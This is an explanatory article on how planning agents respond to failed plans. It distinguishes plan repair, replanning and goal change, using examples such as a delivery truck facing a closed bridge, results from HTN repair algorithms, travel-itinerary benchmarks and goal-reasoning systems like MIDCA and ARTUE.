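# Plan Repair or Goal Change: How Agents Should Respond When a Plan Fails

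## What can an agent do when its plan fails?

An agent's plan rests on predictions, and it can fail when some of them turn out wrong. The agent can then change part of the plan so that it still reaches the same goal (plan repair), discard the plan and make another for the same goal (replanning), or replace, weaken, postpone or drop the goal itself (goal change). Confusing these responses can lead an agent to give up a goal it could have reached with a small change to its plan.

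### States, actions, goals and plans

Most of the vocabulary comes from classical planning, the simplest form of the problem. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the goal holds.

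*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) uses the example of a person at home behind a locked door, without the keys. Three facts describe each state (whether the person is inside, whether the door is locked, and whether the person has the keys), so there are eight possible states. The goal is to be outside with the keys. One plan is to fetch the keys, which are needed to unlock the door, then unlock it and leave. The goal doesn't specify whether the door ends up locked, so two of the eight states satisfy it.

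The standard notation takes its name from STRIPS, the planner that Shakey's builders wrote in 1971. In the version that Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, give, a planning task is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩: the possible facts F, the actions A, an initial state I and a goal G, where I and G are both subsets of F. An action a deletes the facts DEL(a) and adds the facts ADD(a), so taking it in state s leads to the state

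γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a).

Γ(s, π) is the state reached by executing the sequence of actions π from state s. The sequence π is a plan if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and G ⊆ Γ(I, π). Every action has a cost, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

Aiello and Georgievski list seven assumptions behind classical planning. The states are finite in number, the agent knows the initial state completely, every action has exactly one outcome, only the agent's actions change the world, a plan either satisfies the goal or does not, plans are ordered sequences, and time is not represented explicitly. When the agent knows its initial state, its actions always have the predicted outcomes and nothing else changes the world, a correct plan cannot fail. Aha points out in *Goal Reasoning* (2018) that the classical formulation also has no execution monitoring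 and does not let the agent change the goal it was given.

### How plans come to fail

Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, describes a service robot that has to fetch an object from one room and put it down in another. It plans to go into the hall, drive to room 1, pick up the object, drive to room 2, and put the object down. An action may fail if the gripper slips on a doorknob. An outside event may interfere if someone loads a different object onto the robot, leaving no room for the one it was sent to fetch. Or the object may not be in room 1, in which case the plan was wrong from the start because the model of the world was wrong. Pozanco and colleagues add a resource shortfall, in which a delivery truck burns more fuel than expected and will run out before the end of the plan, even if every action so far has succeeded.

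A plan can still work after something unexpected happens. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes anomalies from predicted failures in hierarchical task network (HTN) planners, which break large tasks into smaller ones. An agent faces an anomaly when the observed state differs from the one its model predicted. It faces a predicted failure only if some later step can no longer run from the observed state, and it may learn of this well before it reaches that step. Even if every step can still run, the plan may not reach the goal, so one of the checks Nau proposes is to simulate the rest of the plan from the current state and see whether the goal holds at the end.

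An execution failure is a point at which the world no longer matches what the plan needs, so the rest of the plan will not work as intended. This definition includes some events that help the agent. Suppose someone puts the wanted object onto Nau's robot before the robot has picked it up. The pick-up action requires an empty robot, so the plan has technically failed, and the repair is to delete that step.

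An agent that checks its plan more often notices failures sooner. Nau describes two procedures. The first calls the planner again after every action, which suits unpredictable surroundings but can leave the robot idle while the planner works. The second simulates the remaining plan before each step and calls the planner only if the simulation fails. This requires less planning but may miss a better plan that has since become possible. Both are forms of continuous planning (many authors write "continual"), in which planning goes on while the world changes and the agent acts. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) argued that complex real-world domains require this kind of approach.

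Nau's procedures return only "success", when the goal holds, or "failure", when the planner finds no plan. They don't specify what the agent should do after a "failure".

### The goal lifecycle

*Goal reasoning* is an agent's deliberation about which goals to hold, as distinct from how to reach them. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) describes the goal lifecycle, a model of the stages a goal passes through and the agent's choices at each. The agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into candidate plans, commits to one of them and dispatches it for execution. It then monitors for events that might affect the goal. When such an event occurs, the agent evaluates its effect on the goal and, if there is one, chooses how to resolve it.

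Their example is a vehicle, underwater or in the air, travelling from point x to point y. The plan assumes a certain current or wind, but the real flow differs and pushes the vehicle off course. The vehicle should stay within a band around the planned path if it can (a soft constraint), and it must not leave a box around that band (a hard constraint). The plan also sets an earliest start and a latest finish. The vehicle strays out of the band, and later it nears the edge of the box and crosses it.

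The mildest response is to continue with the plan unchanged. The agent can do this when a vehicle has drifted out of its expected band but is still sure to arrive. The agent can also adjust its expectations. After seeing how much the real path varies, it can widen the band it treats as normal and ignore later drift within it. This changes the agent's model but not how the vehicle steers, so Roberts and colleagues do not regard an adjustment as enough on its own when the event affects the goal.

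Repair changes the plan to suit the new conditions. The agent might send the vehicle new bounds, allow it more time, or switch to steering behaviours that cope better with the current. If an obstacle blocks the route, repair may not help, and the agent can "re-expand" the goal, which means making a new plan from where it is. Roberts and colleagues use "replanning" for repair in one passage and for re-expansion in another. The word is more useful if it means only re-expansion, where the agent discards the old plan.

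In the responses so far, the vehicle is still heading for y. It can also defer the goal if conditions are too bad now but y will still be worth reaching later, or it can abandon y and formulate a new goal. Roberts and colleagues give the example of an underwater craft that detects a ship nearby while measuring salinity. A motion planner would keep measuring and avoid a collision. But depending on where the craft is and whose ship it is, it might do better to make contact, hide, or stop measuring and go back to report. The agent can also drop a goal at any stage. A crude rule would be to drop y as soon as the vehicle leaves the box.

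*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) illustrates deferral with a sea-rescue simulation. A boat with room for two passengers searches the coasts of nine islands for 18 survivors, while waves may knock its passengers overboard. When the boat returns to base with passengers missing, one version of the agent defers its survey of the coasts, puts a search for the missing people on top of its goal stack, and resumes the survey afterwards. The other version has no such search goal. With unlimited time, the version that searched for missing passengers saved many more people whenever the share of wave cells was 10 per cent or more, though it took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two versions performed almost identically, except that searching gave a small advantage at 30 and 40 per cent. Presumably, searching for lost passengers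 left less time to find everyone else, which is the usual problem with deferring a goal when time may run out.

### Where repair ends and goal change begins

Roberts and colleagues group repair, re-expansion, deferral and the adoption of a new goal together as ways to resolve an event, but only the last two change what counts as success. After repair or re-expansion, the agent must still be at y to succeed. After deferral, it must be at y at a different time, and after adopting a new goal, it must achieve something else.

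The notation distinguishes repair and replanning from goal change fairly exactly. Let G be the goal the agent received and s the state after the failure. Any new plan π′ with G ⊆ Γ(s, π′) is a repair or a replanning, even if it barely resembles the old plan. Goal change replaces G with another set G′. If the agent weakens the goal by removing facts from it, more states satisfy it. If the person behind the locked door no longer cares about the keys and only wants to be outside, four states satisfy the goal instead of two. Every plan for the old goal also solves the weaker one, but a plan for the weaker one may leave the keys on the table. A replacement goal can also differ more from the original. Pozanco and colleagues mention a driver who meets a roadblock and parks some way from the destination, and they let their truck, which is short of fuel, deliver only one of its two packages or unload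 both at a compromise location.

Subgoals make it harder to tell plan repair from goal change. A planner can work on one subgoal at a time until the agent reaches G. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to meet a friend, and whose immediate goal shifts to fixing the bicycle. The cyclist still wants to meet the friend, and fixing the tyre is a means to that. A cyclist who then gives up on the tyre and takes a bus has repaired the plan a second time, but one who phones the friend to cancel has changed goals.

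The technical vocabulary often doesn't distinguish means from ends. Aha describes a formal model by Cox in which one set of goal transformations includes both deleting a goal and subgoaling. In the architecture of Rizzo and colleagues, a boat switches constantly among the goals of surveying a coast, picking up a survivor and delivering passengers to the base. Its designers gave it all these goals to serve one mission, finding and rescuing survivors, so the people who sent the boat out would consider few of these switches to be goal changes.

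What settles the matter is what those people asked for. Roberts and colleagues supply the distinction when they divide the constraints on a goal into those *given* to the agent, by a human operator or some higher-level process, and those that the agent *added* while working out how to reach it. Replacing a subgoal that the agent chose only as a means is repair. Weakening what someone asked for is goal change, even if the weakening is slight and sensible. (An operator who marks a path as merely preferred has already given the vehicle leave to stray from it.)

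Extending a deadline can be plan repair or goal change. Roberts and colleagues list "allowing more time" among the repairs for their drifting vehicle, whereas Rizzo and colleagues store the deadline as part of the goal. In a second simulation by Rizzo and colleagues, two aircraft must survey each area within 50, 70 or 80 time steps, depending on its size. An aircraft that cannot meet a deadline drops the goal and tries to tell a controller, which may hand the area to the other aircraft. Both treatments are defensible, because a deadline may come from the planner or from the operator. If the planner estimated twenty minutes for the crossing and wrote that into its own schedule, extending it to thirty is repair. If the operator wanted the vehicle at y by noon to meet a ship, a plan that gets it there at half past twelve achieves a weaker goal than the one the operator set.

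The hard case is when the planner picked noon for its own convenience and someone then arranged the ship around it. Nau mentions existing commitments as a reason to repair a plan rather than make a new one. Here, the noon constraint started as a means, but the commitment seems to have made it effectively part of what other people are asking for.

### The truck and the closed bridge

A small delivery problem lets us compare the responses numerically. A truck with 20 litres of fuel is at a depot. Today it must deliver to customers at A, B and C and return to the depot, and it cannot refuel anywhere. Six two-way roads connect the four places.

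| Road | Fuel (litres) |
|---|---|
| depot–A | 4 |
| A–B | 4 |
| B–C | 5 |
| C–depot | 5 |
| depot–B | 5 |
| A–C | 5 |

The goal G contains four facts: a delivery at A, a delivery at B, a delivery at C, and the truck at the depot. The truck can drive along a road only if the road is open and the tank holds enough fuel. The planned tour, depot–A–B–C–depot, uses 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 18 litres, which leaves 2 litres to spare.

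The driver reaches A, makes the delivery and has 16 litres of fuel left, enough for the rest of the tour, which would use 14. The driver then finds that the bridge on the road from A to B is closed. The plan has failed because a precondition of its next action is not met. The cause is an outside event if the bridge closed after the truck set out, or a wrong model if it was already closed, but the driver's options at A are the same in both cases.

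Two customers still expect their goods, and five roads are open. The driver could look for another route, which would be repair or replanning. Or the driver could strike B off the list, put it off until tomorrow, or leave B's goods with the customer at C. Each of those would change the goal, since the customer at B asked for a delivery at B today. Striking B off is easy because going from A to C and then home takes only 10 litres. But it is necessary only if no route over the open roads visits both B and C and ends at the depot on 16 litres or less.

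## How does plan repair work, and what does it save?

The driver at A can still make every delivery by going to C, then to B and back to the depot. This takes 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 litres of the 16 in the tank. Every other route over the open roads needs at least 19 litres. Whether a repair procedure finds the 15-litre route depends on how much of the old plan it can change.

### A repair, step by step

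Five actions of the old plan remain: drive from A to B, deliver at B, drive from B to C, deliver at C, and drive from C to the depot. Repair begins by simulating these actions from the current state to find any whose preconditions no longer hold. The first drive fails because the road is closed.

The next step is to find which actions depended on the failed one. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, uses the term "validation footprint" for the broken actions plus every action that relies on them, directly or indirectly. The delivery at B and the drive from B to C both need the truck to be at B. The delivery at C and the drive home need it to be at C, and only the drive from B would have taken it there, so all five actions are in the footprint. If the road from C to the depot had been closed instead, the footprint would have contained only the last drive.

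Tewari derives an average footprint of 1 + R/n actions when one action, chosen at random, breaks in a plan of n actions. R is the number of pairs of actions in which one relies on the other, directly or indirectly. In the truck's plan, four actions rely on the drive to B and two rely on the drive to C, so R = 6 and the average is 1 + 6/5 = 2.2 actions. If no action relied on another, the average would be 1. If each action relied on all the earlier ones, it would be (n + 1)/2, which is 3 for a plan of five actions and 50.5 for a hundred.

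The footprint is an upper limit on the damage, because everything that relied on the broken action can stay if the agent finds a substitute with the same effect. It therefore makes sense to try the smallest change first, which here means finding another way from A to B and keeping the other four actions. The two detours go through the depot (9 litres) and through C (10 litres).

The agent then has to check the repaired plan by simulating it to the end. The four actions it kept need another 10 litres, so the detours bring the total to 19 and 20 litres, and both fail. A procedure that stopped checking once the truck reached B would have accepted the detour through the depot and stranded the truck at C with 2 litres in the tank.

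The agent now has to widen the repair. It can remove all three drives, keep the two deliveries, and look for drives that connect them in either order. This search finds the route through C and B, and in simulation the truck makes both deliveries and gets home. A driver who dropped the delivery to B when the two detours failed would have changed the goal because the repair was too narrow.

### Watching the reasons behind a plan

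The search could have been shorter if the planner had kept a record of its earlier choices. Before the truck set out, the planner chose a tour that used 18 litres over depot–A–C–B–depot, which used 19. Both tours begin with the drive to A, so the truck can switch tours there.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, built a planner that keeps such a record. An agent can't watch every fact about its surroundings, so this planner watches only the facts that influenced its decisions. *Plan-based monitors* track facts that matter to the current plan, such as the preconditions of its actions. *Alternative-based monitors* track facts that led the planner to reject some other option. If the planner chose to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh because Washington had bad weather, it monitors the weather in both cities.

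When one of these facts changes, the planner can alter the plan in three ways. It can *add* to the plan, for instance to restore a condition that no longer holds. It can *cut* actions whose purpose something else has already achieved. Or it can *jump* to an alternative that it had set aside. A monitor can also cover a set of objects. If the truck must carry every package in Pittsburgh, the planner adds a subgoal to load any new package that arrives, and can make a cut when a package is removed.

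The closed bridge requires a jump because the driver can't reopen it. Veloso and colleagues distinguish preconditions that the planner can bring about from "usability conditions", which it can't, such as clear weather for a landing. When a usability condition of the current plan becomes false, adding actions won't restore it, so the planner has to look for an alternative.

Veloso and colleagues added the monitors to an existing planner, Prodigy, and changed the world while Prodigy was still planning. In one test, Prodigy had to achieve a chain of up to 30 subgoals. After 0, 10 or 20 planning steps, they made two facts true, which made a much shorter plan possible. With the monitors, Prodigy switched to the shorter plan and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came later. In another test, they removed a fact that the plan needed and that no action could restore. Prodigy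 produced faulty plans without the monitors and correct ones with them.

Veloso and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and both tests used an artificial domain. Sensing added little overhead there, but they expected the overhead to matter more with a large set of monitors. They also left open how a planner should decide whether a change it has detected is worth acting on.

### The worst case

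Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that repairing a plan isn't guaranteed to take less work than making a new one.

They compared two yes-or-no questions in a version of the STRIPS notation. The planning question is whether a problem has any plan. The modification question starts from an old plan for an old problem and asks whether the new problem has a plan that keeps at least k steps of the old one. If k is zero, the modification question becomes the planning question, so modification can't be easier in general. Both questions are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method answers every case quickly.

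Nebel and Koehler showed that, in these worst-case terms, modifying a plan remains as hard as planning even if the old and new problems differ by one fact in the goal or in the initial state. An agent in the middle of a plan therefore has no worst-case advantage just because its new problem is almost the same as its old one. The truck's problem has changed this little, since its state at A differs from the predicted state only in the closed bridge.

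The reason is easy to see for changes to the goal. An empty plan satisfies an empty goal, so a planner could start there, add the facts of a difficult goal one at a time, and modify its plan after each addition. If every small modification were quick, the planner could solve any planning problem quickly this way.

Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can even be harder than planning afresh. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems for which a computer can quickly decide whether any plan exists, but deciding whether one exists that keeps enough of the old steps is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A planner also can't avoid the difficulty by first finding the largest reusable part of the old plan and then filling the gaps, because finding that part is itself PSPACE-hard.

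These results concern the hardest cases, and Nebel and Koehler note that reuse may still save time in others. For example, they describe how factories write a production plan for a new part by altering the plan for a similar one, which saves a lot of work because similar parts need similar plans. They also point out that practical systems use the old plan as a starting point for the search and keep whatever turns out to be useful, rather than trying to keep as many steps as possible.

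An agent whose plan has just failed avoids part of the work that Nebel and Koehler analyse because, like the driver, it already has the relevant plan. Many reuse systems store a library of old plans and must first find one that resembles the new problem. Matching the objects in two problems as well as possible is NP-hard, and Nebel and Koehler thought it could become a bottleneck.

Their advice depends on why someone wants to reuse a plan. If the purpose is to save planning time, insisting on the smallest possible change is a mistake. Doing so makes sense only if dropping steps the agent has already planned has drawbacks, and the agent may then have to accept a longer search.

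### Plan stability

*Plan stability* is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. The usual measure is a distance, and a smaller distance means a more stable plan. If π is the set of actions in the old plan and π′ the set in the new one, the distance is

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

the number of actions dropped plus the number added. The truck's successful repair drops three drives and adds three others, so its distance from the rest of the old plan is 6. The detour through the depot would have dropped one drive and added two, for a distance of 3, but it ran out of fuel. Stability is therefore useful only for choosing among plans that reach the goal.

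*Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea and argued that stability is valuable in itself. People who supervise an agent, or other agents that work with it, may have arranged their own actions around its plan. The paper compared replanning from scratch with adapting the existing plan, using a repair method built on the planner LPG, when the world had diverged from what the agent expected or the goals had changed. Repair produced more stable plans than replanning, and could produce them more efficiently.

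Tewari cites figures from one of Fox and colleagues' test domains, a timed version of DriverLog, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages. Repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0 per cent. These figures cover only one domain and the first step of each plan. According to Tewari, they also found that repair had a greater advantage on larger problems. This is likely because repair takes more work as the damaged part of the plan grows, while replanning takes more work as the whole problem grows.

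The distance measure doesn't account for the order of actions, so it counts both of the truck's deliveries as unchanged, although C now gets its goods before B. It also gives every action equal weight. The customers probably don't care which roads the truck uses, so to them the new plan may be almost identical to the old one, but the difference would matter to a fuel supplier waiting on the road from C to the depot. Estimating the value of stability therefore requires first deciding which changes matter to someone.

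Repair methods usually try to stay close to the old plan but don't guarantee finding the closest one. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, presented the first method that does. They translate the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem whose optimal plan is the one nearest to the old plan, then give it to an existing planner. For the truck, this would rule out the detours, because there isn't enough fuel for them, and return the plan at distance 6. Finding the nearest plan can still take longer than finding any plan that works, which is the difficulty Nebel and Koehler identified.

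### Repair in hierarchical planners

A hierarchical planner breaks tasks down using *methods*, recipes that list subtasks, until only actions are left. The result is a tree with the original task at the root and the actions at the leaves. This makes repair easier because the planner can redo one branch and keep the others.

Zaidins and colleagues give the example of a traveller who has reached the airport, checked in a bag and ordered a meal when the airline cancels the flight. A good repair finds another flight to the same airport and keeps the meal, the checked bag and the hotel. If the only remaining flights land after the last train has left, the planner also has to repair the branch that takes the traveller from the airport to the hotel.

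They compared three repair algorithms. IPyHOPPER goes back to the task that produced the failed action and looks for another way to carry out that task from the current state. If it finds none, it moves up the tree to a larger task. Once it has a replacement, it simulates the rest of the plan and repairs the next failure in the same way. SHOPFIXER also tries to confine its changes to a small part of the tree, but it tracks which steps depend on which. This tracking takes time to set up, but it lets SHOPFIXER find damage sooner and go straight back to the decision that caused the problem.

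REWRITE turns the repair into a new planning problem. It treats the disturbance as an effect of the agent's last action and requires the new plan to begin with exactly the actions the agent has already carried out. The rest of the plan can be completely different, so REWRITE does nothing to preserve stability.

Zaidins and colleagues proved that the algorithms solve three different problems. REWRITE accepts a repair only if the actions already taken and the new ones together form a plan that the methods could have produced from the start. SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER can abandon a half-finished task and start it again. SHOPFIXER requires the preconditions of both actions and methods to hold, while IPyHOPPER checks only the preconditions of actions. So in theory IPyHOPPER can find every repair that SHOPFIXER can, but IPyHOPPER and REWRITE can each find some repairs that neither of the other two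 algorithms can.

In one satellite problem, a satellite calibrates an instrument and turns towards its target, but the instrument loses its calibration before it can take the image. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER repair the plan by calibrating the instrument again, but REWRITE finds no repair, because the methods in this domain never produce two calibrations without an observation between them. An agent that relied on REWRITE might give up an image that it could have taken after recalibrating.

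Zaidins and colleagues ran their experiments on three standard planning domains: Satellite (scheduling observations), Rovers (collecting data on another planet), and Openstacks (filling orders in a factory). They used 20 problems each from Satellite and Rovers and 30 from Openstacks, and ran each problem 50 times with one random disturbance per run. Each algorithm had 300 seconds to find a repair.

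| Domain | Runs | SHOPFIXER | IPyHOPPER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | all repaired | all repaired | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 973 repaired | 925 repaired | 902 repaired |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | all repaired | 1,455 repaired | all repaired |

(The Rovers figures come from their full table. Their discussion gives somewhat higher numbers of failures, at 35, 97 and 99.)

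In most of its failures, REWRITE proved that no repair existed under its own definition; few were timeouts. On the twentieth Rovers problem, it proved this for 9 of the 50 runs, yet SHOPFIXER repaired all 50. IPyHOPPER's failures were mostly timeouts, including all 45 in Openstacks. But on the third Rovers problem, it exhausted its search without finding a repair in 18 runs, while SHOPFIXER failed in only 14. IPyHOPPER's definition allows every repair that SHOPFIXER can make, so its search must have missed some valid repairs. A program can therefore fail to find a repair because of its definition of repair, the time limit or a gap in its search, even when the goal is still feasible.

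IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on the easier problems, even though it runs in Python and SHOPFIXER is compiled. Its running times varied more, and SHOPFIXER handled larger problems better. REWRITE was usually the slowest because it rebuilds the plan from the beginning. Zaidins and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from its speed, since they had to write their own version and its inventors had not designed it for efficiency.

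The planning domain can also make repair impossible, because a planner can use only the actions the domain defines. Most of these domains were written for making plans and contain no actions for recovering from accidents. In Openstacks, Zaidins and colleagues had to add an action that resets an order before the planners could recover from some disturbances.

### Disrupted itineraries

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repair directly with replanning in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. In each case, a customer has accepted a travel itinerary, but then a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. The agent has to return a complete new itinerary that meets the original requirements, or report that none exists. It can't relax the requirements, so the benchmark keeps plan repair separate from goal change.

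There were 500 cases with one disruption, of which 375 had a solution and 125 did not. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of these had a solution. Yuan and colleagues tested three approaches:

- *Full replanning:* a language model extracts the requirements from the customer's request, and a constraint solver called Z3 searches for a complete itinerary without trying to keep the old one.
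- *Hierarchical repair:* IPyHOPPER reconstructs a task tree from the old itinerary and repairs it, without using a language model.
- *Local editing:* a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary over a limited number of rounds. Yuan and colleagues adapted this approach from a system called iTIMO.

The table shows the results of full replanning and local editing with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the three language models tested. "Changes" means the average number of bookings or planned activities that differed from the old itinerary when the agent succeeded.

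| Approach | Success, one disruption | Changes | Success, two or three | Changes | Mean time, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 9.1 | 6.5 s |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 | 20.2 s |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 67.0% | 2.1 | 31.6 s |

No approach was best on every measure. After one disruption, full replanning and hierarchical repair succeeded almost equally often, but replanning changed far more of the trip. This difference remained in the 346 solvable cases where both succeeded. Repair made exactly one substitution in each of those cases, while replanning made 6.8 changes on average, about a third of the itinerary.

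Full replanning did best when several things went wrong at once. Hierarchical repair was usually quick even then, with a median time of 2.3 seconds, but it hit the 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases, which explains its high mean time. Local editing made few changes, but with one disruption it used about 23,500 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per case, compared with about 1,400 for full replanning. It also succeeded much less often in cases that combined a flight, a hotel and an attraction, solving 19 of 50 with Gemini.

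Yuan and colleagues caution that the three systems differed in their time limits, sets of candidate bookings and chances to correct mistakes, as well as in how much of the plan they could change. The replanner also had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary. With one, it might have made fewer changes, so the results don't show that starting afresh always leads to large changes.

Yuan and colleagues also note that failing to find a repair doesn't establish that none exists. In their results, all 200 cases with several disruptions had a solution, but hierarchical repair failed on 22 of them and local editing with Gemini failed on 66. An agent that responded to each failure by asking the customer to accept a cheaper hotel or a shorter stay would have weakened the goal unnecessarily.

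Trying another approach would have avoided most of these errors. Full replanning with Gemini solved 186 of the 200 cases, hierarchical repair solved 178, and both solved 167, so at least one of them solved 197 (186 + 178 − 167). Among the 375 solvable cases with one disruption, at least one of them solved 373 (360 + 359 − 346). An agent that tried repair first and replanned when repair failed would have kept most of the itinerary in most cases, and would have found no solution in only 5 of the 575 solvable cases.

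## Why change the goal, when better planning might do?

Repair and replanning both keep the goal fixed. In *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1998) argued that a planner in a changing world must often modify its goals as well as its plans. Until then, planners had traditionally responded to new information by refining their current plans. Cox and Veloso extended a planner so that it could select a new goal when the world changed and then solve the new problem completely. They paid particular attention to changes in available resources.

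They called these changes *goal transformations*. A planner can generalise a goal (from a mortared tower to any tower), lower it on a scale (from ten packages to eight), insert a new goal, or retract an old one. It can also apply the identity transformation, which leaves the goal unchanged. Cox later wrote the idea as a function β, which Aha reproduces. Given a state s and a goal g, the agent adopts the goal g′ = β(s, g), which may equal g, and then plans for g′. The notation doesn't specify when g′ should differ from g or require the agent to look for a repair first.

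### Pointless goals and unreachable goals

A goal can become pointless. Suppose a military unit has to secure a town centre, but the fighting moves to a neighbouring area. A planner may still find a correct plan for securing the centre, but carrying it out would do no good. A goal can also become unreachable, for instance when an agent needs three pieces of mortar to build a tower, has only one, and can't get more.

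The delivery truck could face either problem. Suppose the customer at B cancels while the truck is at A. The 15-litre route through C and B still satisfies the original goal, but there is no longer any reason to stop at B. Now suppose the customer still wants the goods, but a leak leaves only 12 litres in the tank, so the truck can't make both deliveries and get home. In either situation the driver might drop B, deliver at C and return to the depot, using 10 litres.

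The driver can tell from the fuel gauge and a road map that the full goal is unreachable, but not that a delivery has become pointless, because that depends on what the customer wants. In the notation of classical planning, an agent that has only the actions A, the current state s and the goal G can in principle discover that no plan reaches G. Since none of these represents why someone wanted G, the agent can't discover that G has stopped being useful.

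Better planning can help with goals that only seem unreachable. In the itinerary tests, full replanning often found a solution when local editing had failed. But if an agent's goal is to secure the wrong part of town, better planning would only help it secure that part more effectively.

The commander could have avoided this by giving the unit a broader goal, such as holding whichever area the fighting reaches. Moving to the neighbouring area would then be plan repair. So a goal may become pointless because someone gave the agent a means without telling it the end.

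### A tower with too little mortar

One experiment tested the thesis in MIDCA, an agent architecture with two layers. The lower layer plans and acts, and the upper layer monitors the lower one and can change its goals. The task was a version of the blocks world, a standard planning problem in which an agent stacks blocks on a table. MIDCA's developers added mortar, which makes a tower sturdier. The agent can stack blocks with or without mortar, and each mortared joint uses one piece of mortar.

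The agent earns one point for each block in a tower and one more for each mortared joint. Suppose the goal is a tower of four blocks with mortar at all three joints. With three pieces of mortar, the agent earns 4 + 3 = 7 points. With only one piece, it can weaken the goal to allow two joints without mortar and earn 4 + 1 = 5 points. If it can't change the goal, no plan will achieve it with one piece, so the agent builds nothing and earns 0.

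The scoring is generous to an agent that weakens its goal. A tower of n blocks is worth 2n − 1 points with all its mortar and n points with none, so an agent that uses no mortar can still earn more than half the maximum. For a tower of four blocks, that is 4 points out of 7.

MIDCA's developers ran 260 instances, varying the amount of mortar and the number of goals. When there was enough mortar, the agents with and without goal change did equally well. When mortar was scarce, the agent that could change its goals scored higher, and the fixed-goal agent's score fell to zero in the hardest cases. With five pieces of mortar, adding goals hurt the fixed-goal agent more.

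As described, the domain has no action for getting more mortar, so an agent that runs short can't repair its plan. The experiment shows that goal change is valuable when repair is impossible, but it doesn't test whether an agent can choose correctly between repair and goal change. If the agent could fetch two more pieces of mortar without a penalty, keeping the goal would earn 7 points and weakening it immediately would earn 5. MIDCA's developers acknowledge that deciding whether to change the plan or the goal is hard and leave it to future work.

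The zero scores also depend on treating the goal as all or nothing. A planner with optional goals, which can satisfy some and skip others, could have mortared one joint and left the other two blocks on the table, earning 3 points for a tower of two blocks. Weakening the other two joints is better because it keeps those blocks in the tower, but the fixed-goal agent's score of 0 exaggerates how much an agent needs goal transformations specifically.

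An agent that can change its goals too easily has the opposite problem. MIDCA's developers warn that such an agent could drop every goal it has, because an empty plan satisfies an empty goal. An agent that can change its goals therefore needs some reason to keep them when they become difficult.

They also describe how engineers could put goal change either in the upper layer, which acts when the planner fails to produce a plan, or in the planner itself. For example, an expert can give a hierarchical planner a method that uses mortar if there is any and otherwise stacks the blocks without it. This version needs no extra reasoning after a failure, but the expert has to anticipate the shortage. Using the upper layer takes more computation but works with any planner.

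If the expert writes the choice into the planner, the program seems only to be planning, but the person who asked for a mortared tower gets a weaker one either way. So whether an agent changes its goal doesn't depend on whether it has a separate component for doing so. Much of the later dispute is only about that component.

### Agents that set themselves new goals

In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) argued for a separate component. They built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and tested it in the TAO (Tactical Action Officer) Sandbox. In *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009) describe it as a naval officer training simulator that they were adapting for research on agents.

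ARTUE follows a model called *goal-driven autonomy*. When the planner makes a plan, it also predicts the state that should follow each action. The agent then repeats four steps as it acts:

1. It compares what it observes with what it expected.
2. If they differ, it looks for an explanation.
3. It uses the explanation to formulate a new goal.
4. It decides which of its goals to pursue next.

Suppose a ship is identifying nearby vessels when it is unexpectedly attacked. ARTUE might explain the attack by assuming there is a hidden submarine, formulate the goal of destroying it, and rank that goal above the original one. Experts write the rules that connect explanations to new goals and assign the numbers that rank the goals.

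*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) added tests in Battle of Survival, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources and fights enemies. Two critical papers give the fullest descriptions of the scenarios here. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the naval scenarios, and *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) describes the game.

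| Scenario | Situation | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting (naval) | A ship is identifying nearby vessels when a hidden submarine attacks | Identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg (naval) | A ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins | Seek shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship |
| SubHunt (naval) | A ship is hunting a submarine that lays mines | Sweep the mines as well |
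| Resource Gathering (game) | There may be titanium closer than the deposit the agent knows about | Go to the closer deposit |
| Escort (game) | Enemies stay hidden until they attack, when it is too late to deploy defences | Deploy defences in advance |
| Exploration (game) | Some paths turn out to be impassable | Give up the goals that are out of reach |

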